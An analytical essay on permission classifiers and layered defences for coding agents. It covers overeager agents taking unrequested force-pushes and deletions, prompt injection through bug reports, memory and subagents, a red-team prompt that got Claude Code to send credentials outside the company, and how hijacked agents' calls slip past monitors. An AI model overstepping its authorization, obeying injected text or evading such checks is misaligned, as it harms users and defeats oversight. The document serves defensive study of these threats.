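In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had detected the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

The session usually contained something that resembled consent. For example, a user had written "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push that the user never mentioned. Or the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as general permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is unsurprising, because a stricter classifier will also block more actions that users wanted.

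*Overeager Coding Agents (2026)*, which introduces a benchmark for overeager behaviour, points out that users rarely list the actions that are off-limits, so the agent has to infer them. It treats the resulting risk as a matter of authorization, not capability, since an agent can finish the task perfectly and still do damage along the way. Auto mode adds slightly to the problem because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, and answering those questions is one of the main ways a user gives specific consent.

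In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested gates on vague requests. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, on 128 tasks from AmPermBench, a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of each request unclear. The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files or branches. For each task, an answer key defined which items the agent was allowed to change. The researchers then added a sentence stating those limits to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions to the gates.

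| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorized actions blocked, original request | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Out-of-scope actions allowed, limits stated | 8% | 20% to 26% | 20% |
| Authorized actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

With the original requests, the gates could hardly distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorized ones. Claude Code's classifier, for example, blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdicts also changed between runs. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's classifier three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

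These miss rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17%, but they measure something different. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the gate had no access to it. Even a careful human reviewer with the same record might have approved many of these actions.

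Still, the gate could have treated the missing information as a reason to block. Auto mode's principle is that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user agrees, and this seems to cover a colleague's files. The classifier applied that principle less than half the time, and when it did block an action, the action was often legitimate. This fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the weak point is judging consent.

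Stating the limits helped the gates a great deal and the agents even more. The added sentence might, for instance, allow the agent to delete only files in the development area that belong to a particular user and project. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken statements.

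Replacing Codex's and Qwen Code's reviewers with larger models from the same companies left their miss rates about the same or slightly worse. Switching Claude Code's reviewer to Claude Opus 5.5 cut its misses from 10 to 1, but this doesn't show better judgment, because the model refused to answer every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

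Codex made another kind of error, which came from how it combines risk and permission. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always noting that the action was small or reversible. The reviewer had correctly rated those 16 actions as poorly authorized, but its policy gave the lack of permission less weight than the low expected damage.

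### How many blocks are false alarms

A false-positive rate of 0.4% matters because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. The table below applies Anthropic's March error rates, 0.4% and 17%, to 100,000 reviewed actions. The shares of dangerous actions in it are invented, because nobody has published the real share for any agent.

| Dangerous actions (invented share) | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | False alarms among all blocks |
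|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 98% |

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the gate produces about five false alarms for every correct block. The fast stage alone would produce about 91. With both stages, false alarms and correct blocks are roughly equal when about one action in 200 is dangerous, which seems high for ordinary programming.

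The gate is still useful because it stops 83% of the dangerous actions and most false alarms lead only to a retry. But someone who looks through the denied actions and finds that most were fine may start to override denials by habit, just as people approve prompts by habit.

Raw counts of denials are hard to interpret because they can include false alarms. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. That may be right, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. If Gusto's sessions have around that many reviewed actions, false alarms alone would produce the 10%.

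### OpenAI's figures

The same caution applies to OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which the reviewer examined 720 and denied 7. These counts show how rarely Auto-review interrupts anyone, but we can't use them to judge its accuracy because Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the 7 denied actions, or of the 713 approved ones, were dangerous.

In a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. The other 0.9% is the nearest thing to a false-positive rate in OpenAI's results, but users approve nearly everything, so some of those denials may have been correct. OpenAI also gives an approval rate of 99.93%, which counts every action that stayed inside the sandbox as approved. Changing the denominator this way makes the denial rate about thirteen times smaller, so Anthropic's 0.4% and OpenAI's 0.9% can't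 be compared directly.

To test how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases, because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few of them. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, so its false-negative rate was 9.7%. That is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the two figures don't show which gate is better. Anthropic's cases were real, and invented cases are often easier because whoever writes one usually makes the danger fairly clear, while many of Anthropic's misses involved ambiguous consent. Anthropic also tested only 52 cases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, a range that includes 9.7%.

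### People and auto mode on the same commands

Whether such miss rates are acceptable depends on the alternative. For its August article, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or rejected the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

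The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked (937 − 800) and 110 that neither blocked (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
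|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of them, leaving 110 that both allowed. At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have blocked about 16. Some of the commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

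The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, and better than the 97% approval rate from real use, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

But the testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working on somebody else's code and a mistake would not affect them. The maintainer in the bug report example knows what is in her configuration file and would have to deal with a leak, so she would probably do better than 13.6%, at least early in the day. It is not known how much better.

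The commands were also of a kind that a gate comparing actions with requests should catch. They were clearly dangerous, and since the software inserted them at an arbitrary point, they presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. The study contained few, if any, of the cases that auto mode finds hard, where the user has said something that almost covers the action. The article also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in the same sessions, so it compares only how often each missed dangerous ones.

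### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users, unlike testers, had something at stake. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account owners had agreed to share their data. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

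Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity.

Users chose their own mode, however, which could explain some of the difference. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. People who follow that advice will do their riskiest work in manual mode, so a larger share of manual sessions will end in serious harm even if they vet actions as well as the classifier does.

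The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both modes if its systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, since 2.6 × 2.4% is about 6.3%. This could happen if the classifier's denials drew attention to those sessions. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often, the real gap would be wider than it looks. The article also gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate the statistical uncertainty.

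Anthropic commissioned the tester study, ran the session analysis, and published both in the article announcing auto mode as the default, so it had an obvious interest in the results. For blatantly dangerous commands, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that more careful testers or a less favorable choice of commands would probably narrow it but not reverse it. The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% is much less reliable, because differences in how people choose their mode could explain all of it.

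## How injected instructions reach a gate during a task

The overeager actions in Anthropic's March test came from agents that were trying to help, and no one had designed those actions to evade the classifier. With prompt injection, an attacker can choose text that makes a particular error more likely. When the maintainer starts the task herself, the gate can compare the agent's actions with a trustworthy request. But a stranger's text can still affect the verdict if the gate reads it, if it changes what the agent proposes, or if the agent stores it and uses it in a later task.

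### Text that the gate reads

Codex's reviewer receives relevant tool outputs, so a sentence in the bug report can reach both the agent and its reviewer word for word. OpenAI relies on the reviewer to recognize when such text is an injected instruction. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer should block actions that follow untrusted content against the user's instructions. To do that, it must distinguish instructions in the bug report from the user's, and the agent may have just failed to do so when reading the same text. The reviewer's narrower job should help, but the reviewer is still a language model that reads instructions and data in one stream.

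Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so outside text reaches it only when the agent copies that text into a tool call. For example, if the agent copies an error message from a bug report into a test file, the message becomes part of a tool call, and the classifier may read it when checking later actions.

### Text that changes what the agent proposes

A classifier that doesn't read the injected text can still approve the action the attacker wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent may also get past the classifier. The classifier evaluates the tool call, which a hijacked agent writes in its usual style, without the hostile wording that prompted it.

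The further the agent has strayed from the user's task, the more likely the gate is to catch the injection. If the agent has adopted the stranger's aim, its call serves a purpose the maintainer never mentioned, such as uploading her configuration file, and comparing the call with her request will usually expose it. The injection is harder to catch when the agent keeps to the maintainer's aim but takes one detail from the stranger, like the extra package in the bug report. The call then fits her request, so the gate can catch it only if it has information about where the detail came from or whether she would accept it.

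### Text that comes back in a later task

Agents increasingly keep information between tasks. Anthropic lists several stores that an agent reloads whenever it starts, including the product's memory, CLAUDE.md files, the folders the agent works in, and the saved state of scheduled or long-running agents. An injection that gets into one of these stores remains there after the task that introduced it ends.

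Hostile text may lead an agent to save a note during one task, and that note may lead to a harmful call weeks later. A gate has little basis for blocking the note when the agent saves it, and in the later task the agent has read nothing hostile from outside.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can read a false claim about a user's wishes in an email and save it to memory as the user's own preference, losing track of who wrote it. The agent might then mishandle every later invoice, whereas without memory it might mishandle only one.

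They tested how often planted text survives this process. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, with a fresh session for each task. Before each session, a memory system supplied notes that seemed relevant, and afterwards it stored a record of what had happened. The researchers added an instruction to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They repeated the experiment with five memory systems:

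| | Lowest of the five systems | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in which memory stored at least part of the instruction | 61% | 99% |
| Later tasks for which memory supplied at least part of it | 33% | 90% |
| Later tasks in which the agent carried it out | 8% | 21% |
| Sequences in which the agent carried it out at least once after the first session | 15% | 46% |

Four of the systems nearly always stored some version of the instruction, so the differences between them arose mostly at retrieval. Graphiti, which searches a network of facts, returned the instruction least often. In one run that the researchers inspected, it had stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

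The planted text also spread within memory. In 18% to 40% of the later sessions where it reappeared, at least some of it came from entries that the memory system had created or rewritten after the first session. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those later entries.

These sequences started with empty memory, which probably makes the results worse than they would be for an established user. In a separate test, when the researchers first filled memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, every system supplied the planted text less often, and with one system the agent never acted on it in a later task. The experiments also had no gate, so the results include attempted and completed actions that a gate might have stopped.

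In Claude Code, text added to CLAUDE.md from an outside source would reach both the agent and the classifier in every session, and it would look like standing instructions from the project's owners.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection do not address stored text, and that agents retrieve memories without checking where they came from. Anthropic thinks classifiers that check what an agent loads at the start of a session will need to become more common.

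### Screening what the agent reads

Developers also place classifiers between outside text and the agent. In Claude Code, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans each tool result, including files, web pages, command output and responses from outside services, before the agent reads it. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning for the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

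The probe warns the agent about suspicious text but doesn't remove it. False alarms therefore do little harm, because the maintainer's agent can still use a bug report that the probe has wrongly flagged. But the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning. Anthropic's documentation does not list the probe's warnings among the action classifier's inputs, so the classifier apparently doesn't receive them when it judges the agent's next call.

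Scanning adds delay, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs later. If an injection makes the agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

Chrome has a classifier that checks every page the agent sees. Parker explains that it runs in parallel with the model that plans the agent's actions, so the planning model may already have read a hostile page by the time the classifier flags it. Chrome then prevents the agent from acting on the flagged content. The classifier checks for content that deliberately targets the model, and Parker acknowledges that it can't flag everything. It presumably wouldn't flag a page that is merely wrong, although such a page could lead the agent to the same bad action.

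### Canary's three votes

*Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, keeps suspicious material away from the agent. It was designed for jobs such as reviewing a new version of a software package, which may contain both malicious code and text meant to influence the reviewing agent. GitHub Next considers labeling outside text as data useful but insufficient, because the agent still reads the hostile text along with the label.

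Canary starts from a written policy that defines what counts as harmful for the job, such as attempts to steer the agent or code that steals passwords. An optional quick check can catch obvious cases. Three language models, called detectors, then read the material, and each answers "harmful" or "harmless". The detectors have no tools, so text that fools one can cause a wrong vote but can't make it run a command. GitHub Next tells developers to act on Canary's final decision and ignore the detectors' reasoning.

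Ordinary software checks and counts the votes. Two matching votes decide the result, and if no two match, Canary blocks the material. Any three valid votes must include a matching pair, so this default applies only when a detector returns an unusable answer or none. A detector that is unsure but still answers "harmless" doesn't trigger it.

In June 2026, GitHub Next tested several versions on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The harmful inputs were 200 changes to software packages that contained malicious code and 95 conversations containing prompt injections from a public competition. The harmless inputs were 200 changes to ordinary packages and the same 95 conversations with the injections removed.

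| | Harmful inputs missed (of 295) | Harmless inputs blocked (of 295) |
|---|---|---|
| One premium detector (Claude Opus 4.8) | 3 (1.0%) | 0 |
| Best ensemble of three cheaper detectors | 4 (1.4%) | 0 |
| An ensemble with one still cheaper detector | 4 (1.4%) | 3 (1.0%) |

These are good results, but the difference between three and four misses is too small to show that the premium detector is better than the best ensemble. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson method) run from about 0.3% to 2.9% for the premium detector and 0.5% to 3.4% for the best ensemble. GitHub Next also chose the best ensemble using the same inputs it used to report the score, so the ensemble probably looks slightly better than it is.

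The totals are even less informative about prompt injection, because GitHub Next does not report how many misses came from each set. The premium detector missed between 0 and 3 of the 95 injections (0% to 3.2%), depending on how many of its three misses were malicious packages.

Half the test inputs were harmful, but in real use harmless inputs would vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false-positive rate would matter. A screen with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a one in 20 chance of blocking none of 295 harmless inputs, so the test can't firmly rule out that rate. Real conversations with the injections removed make good controls, because the detectors can't succeed just by recognizing the topic. But those controls may include few harmless texts that resemble injections, such as a bug report full of legitimate instructions.

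A fixed set of attacks can't show how well Canary would do against someone who studies it and adjusts. The competition's entrants wrote their text to influence agents and had no reason to fool Canary's detectors as well. The test also didn't include the agent Canary is supposed to protect, so it doesn't show whether the three or four missed inputs would have done any harm.

### Multiplying the layers

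Even an imperfect screen could be valuable if an attack also has to get past other layers. Anthropic argues that beating both of its layers is significantly harder than beating either one, because an injection has to evade the probe and then get the agent to make a call that the classifier approves without ever reading the text that misled the agent.

For a screen that blocks whatever it detects, the attack success rate is the product of three probabilities:

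P(success) = P(screen misses) × P(agent complies | screen misses) × P(gate approves | screen misses and agent complies)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second and third probabilities cover only the attacks that have got that far. The formula is exact even if the layers tend to fail together.

Multiplying rates from separate tests of each layer can underestimate how many attacks succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and the screen misses 10% of them. Without a screen, the agent would comply with 5% of the attempts, proposing 500 harmful calls, and the gate would approve 10% of those calls. Multiplying the three rates predicts 5 successful attacks. But the attacks that the screen misses may be unusually subtle, and the agent may comply with 20% of them. If the resulting calls also look unusually ordinary and the gate approves 20% of them,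 40 attacks will succeed.

| | Rate in separate tests | Predicted attacks remaining | Rate among attacks that got this far | Actual attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen misses | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Agent complies | 5% | 50 | 20% | 200 |
| Gate approves | 10% | 5 | 20% | 40 |

In this example, the attack success rate is 0.4%, eight times the predicted 0.05%, even though each separate rate was correct. The 1,000 attacks that the screen missed accounted for 200 of the 500 harmful calls and 40 of the gate's 50 wrong approvals.

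If a screen only adds a warning, as Claude Code's probe does, the calculation needs one more term, because an attack can still succeed after it is detected. In the same example, the other 300 harmful calls come from attacks that the screen detects. If the warning prevents nine in ten of these calls, 30 remain. The gate approves 10 in 300 such calls, so about one more attack succeeds.

Multiplying the separate rates could also make the system look less safe than it is, if the bluntest instructions are both the most effective on the agent and the easiest for the screen to detect.

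### How often layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks in a gate miss the same actions, using 560 actions written as test cases, all of which a gate should block. Two reviewer models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both models missed 5.2%, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the models both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

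A formula in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, shows how far correlation can raise the joint miss rate. If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same inputs, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the two reviewer models, the product is 0.011 and the square root is about 0.094. A correlation of 0.43 therefore adds about 0.041, which gives the observed 5.2%.

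The second reviewer still helped, cutting the misses from 59 to 29, but by much less than multiplying the reviewers' miss rates would predict. Choosing reviewers from different companies didn't clearly help. Yang found no advantage among the pairs with reliable records of which model had answered. GitHub Next concludes from its own comparison that mixing model families matters, but its published results differ by only a few errors.

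These measurements don't establish how correlated errors are between auto mode's checks. All of Yang's gates read the same text, whereas Anthropic's probe reads tool results and its classifier reads tool calls, which is a good reason to expect less correlation than between two reviewers of the same call. But the agent and the classifier are both Claude models by default, and they may make some of the same mistakes about what a user would accept. Anthropic's March article gives no miss rate for the probe and no approval rate for calls proposed by hijacked agents, so readers can't calculate the product.

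Adding layers helps only up to a point if some attacks defeat all of them for the same reason. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a formal framework for layered safeguards, notes that layers with the same training data, base models or infrastructure fail together. If a shared weakness could defeat every layer in 1% of cases, adding layers with that weakness cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below 1%. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the layers around agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

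Separate tests are even less informative when an attacker adapts. Yang's actions were fixed in advance, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks against a stack of seven safeguards meant to stop older chat models from producing harmful answers. Wherever they had enough data to compare, the attack success rate estimated from the separate layers was lower than the rate they measured against the whole stack.

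## When the instruction that starts the task comes from an outsider

When an outsider opens an issue that automatically starts the agent and the issue's text becomes the task, a classifier that compares the agent's actions with the request checks only whether the agent is doing what the outsider asked.

### The same actions under two requests

If the maintainer types "reproduce the bug in this issue", the agent receives the issue's text as a tool result. Auto mode's classifier never reads that result and judges the agent's actions against the maintainer's request.

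If the issue's text arrives where the user's message would normally be, the classifier treats all of it as the user's own words. The classifier then has no trustworthy standard for judging the agent's actions, and it reads the hostile text that Anthropic meant to keep away from it.

Anthropic's published rules suggest how the verdicts would change if nothing marked the text as an outsider's:

| Proposed action | The maintainer wrote the request | The stranger's issue is the request |
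|---|---|---|
| Install a package that the project doesn't declare | Uncertain, because she never mentioned it | Probably allowed if the issue names the package |
| Force-push a shared branch | Blocked, because she never asked for it | Probably allowed if the issue names the branch |
| Upload the configuration file to an outside address | Blocked | Probably still blocked, because no request can lift this rule |

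The force-push shows the main weakness, which is that a stranger can meet auto mode's requirement for a specific approval just by naming the action and the branch. Apart from the rule against exfiltration, the default block rules are written as if whoever wrote the user's message had the right to ask.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate doesn't cover this situation, because those cases came from sessions where the user's messages really were the user's.

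The gate can't refuse every request from an outsider, because the company set up the agent to act on bug reports. It needs another standard for deciding which actions to allow, such as standing instructions from someone at the company or a fixed list of the changes a run may make.

### An outsider's prompt, launched by an employee

An outsider's instructions can also reach the agent through a user with real authority. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt attached. The employee launched Claude Code with that prompt. Most of it read like routine instructions, but following it meant sending private credentials outside the company. The agent completed the harmful task in 24 of 25 runs.

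Anthropic explains that defences based on the user's intent had nothing anomalous to detect because the employee supplied the instruction. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. That is a fair point about authority, since the agent is meant to follow the user's plain instructions, although some contractors would have asked why a routine task needed credentials.

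With 24 successes in 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 80% to 99% (Wilson method). But this covers only the variation between runs of one prompt. Other prompts might have done much worse, and the exercise doesn't show how often employees would fall for such an email.

The exercise also doesn't measure auto mode. Anthropic published its description of auto mode in March, a month later, and doesn't say in its account of the exercise whether the classifier was running. The 24 runs show that the agent would carry out the prompt despite whatever defences were active, but they can't be used to calculate the classifier's false-negative rate.

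Auto mode's current rules might well block the same upload. Anthropic's argument holds for a classifier that only compares actions with the request, but a rule against sending secrets outside the organization, no matter who asks, can work even when the request looks normal. It is less clear how reliably a language model applies such a rule when the user's message presents the upload as a routine step. Anthropic doesn't report whether the user requested the upload in any of the synthetic exfiltration attempts in its March test.

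Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation, meaning network controls that block the upload regardless of intent and file limits that keep the agent from accessing the credentials.

After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team then added a unique marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. The text that the employee had launched as an instruction was now something any of those agents might come across.

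### Orders from other agents

A subagent receives its order where a user's message would appear, so an order influenced by a stranger's text will look like a user's request to both the subagent and the classifier that vets its actions.

According to Anthropic, auto mode therefore runs its classifier at both ends of the handoff. When the agent delegates a task, the classifier can compare the instruction with the real user's messages and block it. If the maintainer asked the agent to reproduce a bug and the agent tells a subagent to upload the maintainer's configuration file, the classifier can still recognize that the agent chose to give that instruction.

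The check on an instruction to a subagent can judge only what the instruction contains. An instruction to follow the reproduction steps in the issue fits the maintainer's request, but the subagent reads those steps later. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions, but by then it may lack the context to know what the maintainer intended. Vague instructions are therefore a problem for this check even when they are written in good faith.

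When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full action history, because the subagent may have been hijacked by something it read during the task. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a security warning to the results and still passes them to the delegating agent. The warning may keep that agent from relying on the results, but it can't undo anything the subagent has already done. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose a warning, but presumably it didn't want to lose all of the subagent's work to a false alarm.

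The review may also find nothing wrong if the subagent took only harmless actions but repeated a false claim from a web page. A subagent can protect the main agent by reading outside material and returning only structured facts. But the main agent may trust the subagent's report more than it would trust the page itself, a broader danger that Anthropic calls trust escalation.

Agents can also message each other while they work. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier reviews each of these messages before Claude Code delivers it.

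When one agent delegates a task to another, the classifier checks the task against the user's request, so the check works only if that request is trustworthy. If an outsider wrote the issue that started the first agent, the issue appears to be the user's request. An instruction to carry out the issue then matches that request exactly, and the classifier has no basis for blocking it.

### Schedules, webhooks and saved prompts

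Many agents now start with no user present, either on a schedule or when another system sends a message (a webhook). In Claude Code, a user can save a prompt as a scheduled task that runs at set times, when another program calls it, or after an event in a GitHub repository, such as a new pull request.

Anthropic treats the saved prompt as something between a user's message and outside text. The agent accepts the prompt as its task. But the trigger shows only that an authorized session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier, so Anthropic doesn't count it as live user input, and it can't serve as approval or consent for actions during the run.

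A message from a user who is present normally both sets the task and permits risky steps. If the classifier treats these separately, a saved prompt can tell the agent to maintain a branch every night without authorizing a force-push, even if the prompt mentions one. The drawback is that some legitimate overnight work will stop until a person approves it.

Claude Code gives less authority to text that another program sends with the trigger. It wraps the text in a block labeled as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says to. For example, a monitoring system might send an error alert, and the saved prompt might tell the agent to investigate the alert in that block. Anyone who has the task's access token can send text, so the label also reduces the damage from a leaked token.

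The protection depends on how the owner words the saved prompt. "Investigate this alert" lets the sender control the topic, while "do whatever this alert asks" lets the sender control the task. The label is also only a cue, and Ye and colleagues found that models can give such cues little weight.

GitHub Agentic Workflows is GitHub's system for automated agents. According to GitHub, outside systems such as the issue tracker Jira can start these workflows by sending a request with an access token. The token shows that a system the project has authorized sent the request, but the ticket inside could come from any customer who can file one.

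Labels matter more when the run has broad rights. A Claude Code scheduled task acts as its owner, so its commits and pull requests carry the owner's name. By default, the agent can also write to all of the owner's connected services, although some actions pause for permission. Anthropic advises users to limit each task to the repositories, network access and services it needs. Otherwise, a stranger who opens a pull request may start a run that can post messages or change records in the owner's name.

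### Runs that anyone can start

GitHub Agentic Workflows starts the agent with far fewer rights. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. It runs coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, inside GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. Maintainers write the agent's instructions in a text file, which a compiler turns into a fixed sequence of jobs. When a stranger's issue starts a run, the stranger decides when the agent runs and supplies some of its input, but the task still comes from the maintainers' file.

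Microsoft (2026) reports seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use AI-assisted workflows from several vendors. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the system's security design, assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

As GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes it, a run goes through these jobs in order:

| Job | What it does | What it can change on GitHub |
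|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Checks the role of whoever triggered the run | Nothing |
| Activation | Cleans up the text of the issue or comment | Nothing |
| Agent | Does the work and records the changes it wants | Nothing |
| Threat detection | Reads the recorded changes and passes or fails the run | Nothing |
| Safe outputs | Makes the changes | Only the kinds of change that the maintainers declared |

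The role check can exclude outsiders altogether, and other GitHub settings do something similar. Workflows triggered by pull requests ignore any from forks (copies of the repository that outsiders typically use to propose changes) unless the maintainers allow them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Since June, organizations have also been able to set rules on which people, roles, apps and events may trigger workflows. A trial mode shows what a rule would block before it takes effect (GitHub, 2026).

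GitHub also limits what some runs can do based on how they started. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) defines a trigger as untrusted if anyone other than a repository collaborator could cause the event. Runs that start this way and share the main branch's cache (files saved to speed up later runs) can now read the cache but not write to it. Previously, such a run could leave altered files there, and a later, trusted run would load them. The rule depends on the kind of event, so a run loses write access even if a maintainer caused it. This is slightly too strict, but it means GitHub doesn't have to judge anyone's text or intentions.

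None of this helps a project that wants outsiders to start runs. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance uses a workflow called Repo Assist that runs on every new issue or pull request and sorts it with labels and comments. For public repositories, GitHub by default removes content from anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator before the agent's tools return it. A workflow like Repo Assist has to loosen that filter because its purpose is to read what outsiders write.

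The clean-up in the activation job is also only a partial defence, because it doesn't remove instructions to the agent written in ordinary English. It disables mentions that would notify other users, converts markup tags to plain text, removes links to unlisted domains and truncates very long text.

### Requests instead of actions

GitHub's main protection is that the agent can't make changes itself. It runs with read-only access to the repository, in a container whose firewall allows connections only to listed domains. To post a comment or open a pull request, it files a structured request, called a safe output, which the system stores until the agent has finished. A later job makes the changes using a write token that the agent never has access to.

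Maintainers declare in advance which kinds of change a workflow may request and can limit the number of each, for example to three pull requests per run. If Repo Assist may only label and comment, a request to close an issue fails however persuasive the stranger's text was, because the software checks the request only against the list of permitted changes.

The software also controls where a change goes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that, by default, the target of a change come from the event that started the run. An agent started by issue 40 can comment on issue 40 but not on issue 12. Maintainers can set a different target or let the agent choose one, but a request from the agent can't change that setting. Under this default, the issue number comes from GitHub's own record of the event, which solves part of the provenance problem that auto mode's classifier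 has with identifiers.

With this design, nobody has to decide whether the stranger's wishes are legitimate. People with authority over the project set the list of permitted changes, which is the same whoever starts the run. But the agent can't do anything useful that the maintainers didn't anticipate, so the design suits sorting bug reports better than an open-ended programming session.

### One verdict on the whole run

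A comment or code change that the list permits may still be bad. GitHub's threat detector, a reviewer model, checks the agent's output for harmful content before the safe outputs job publishes it. Canary, GitHub Next's screening tool, runs earlier and checks outside material before the agent reads it.

The detector receives the requested changes, a patch (the exact lines of code the agent wants to add or remove) and the workflow's prompt. It can't access the live repository or the state of the agent's session. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a verdict with a list of reasons and three yes-or-no fields, which cover prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. A "yes" in any field fails the run and blocks all the changes. The changes are also blocked if the detector crashes or can't finish.

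When an outsider writes the request, a check on user intent has no trusted request to compare the agent's actions against. The prompt gives the detector a similar standard, because the maintainers' instructions describe what the workflow is for. The detector can check whether a proposed code change fits the job of sorting issues, even though a stranger started the run. But if a workflow inserts the issue's text into its prompt, the detector presumably processes the stranger's words too, with the same risk of confusing them with the maintainers'.

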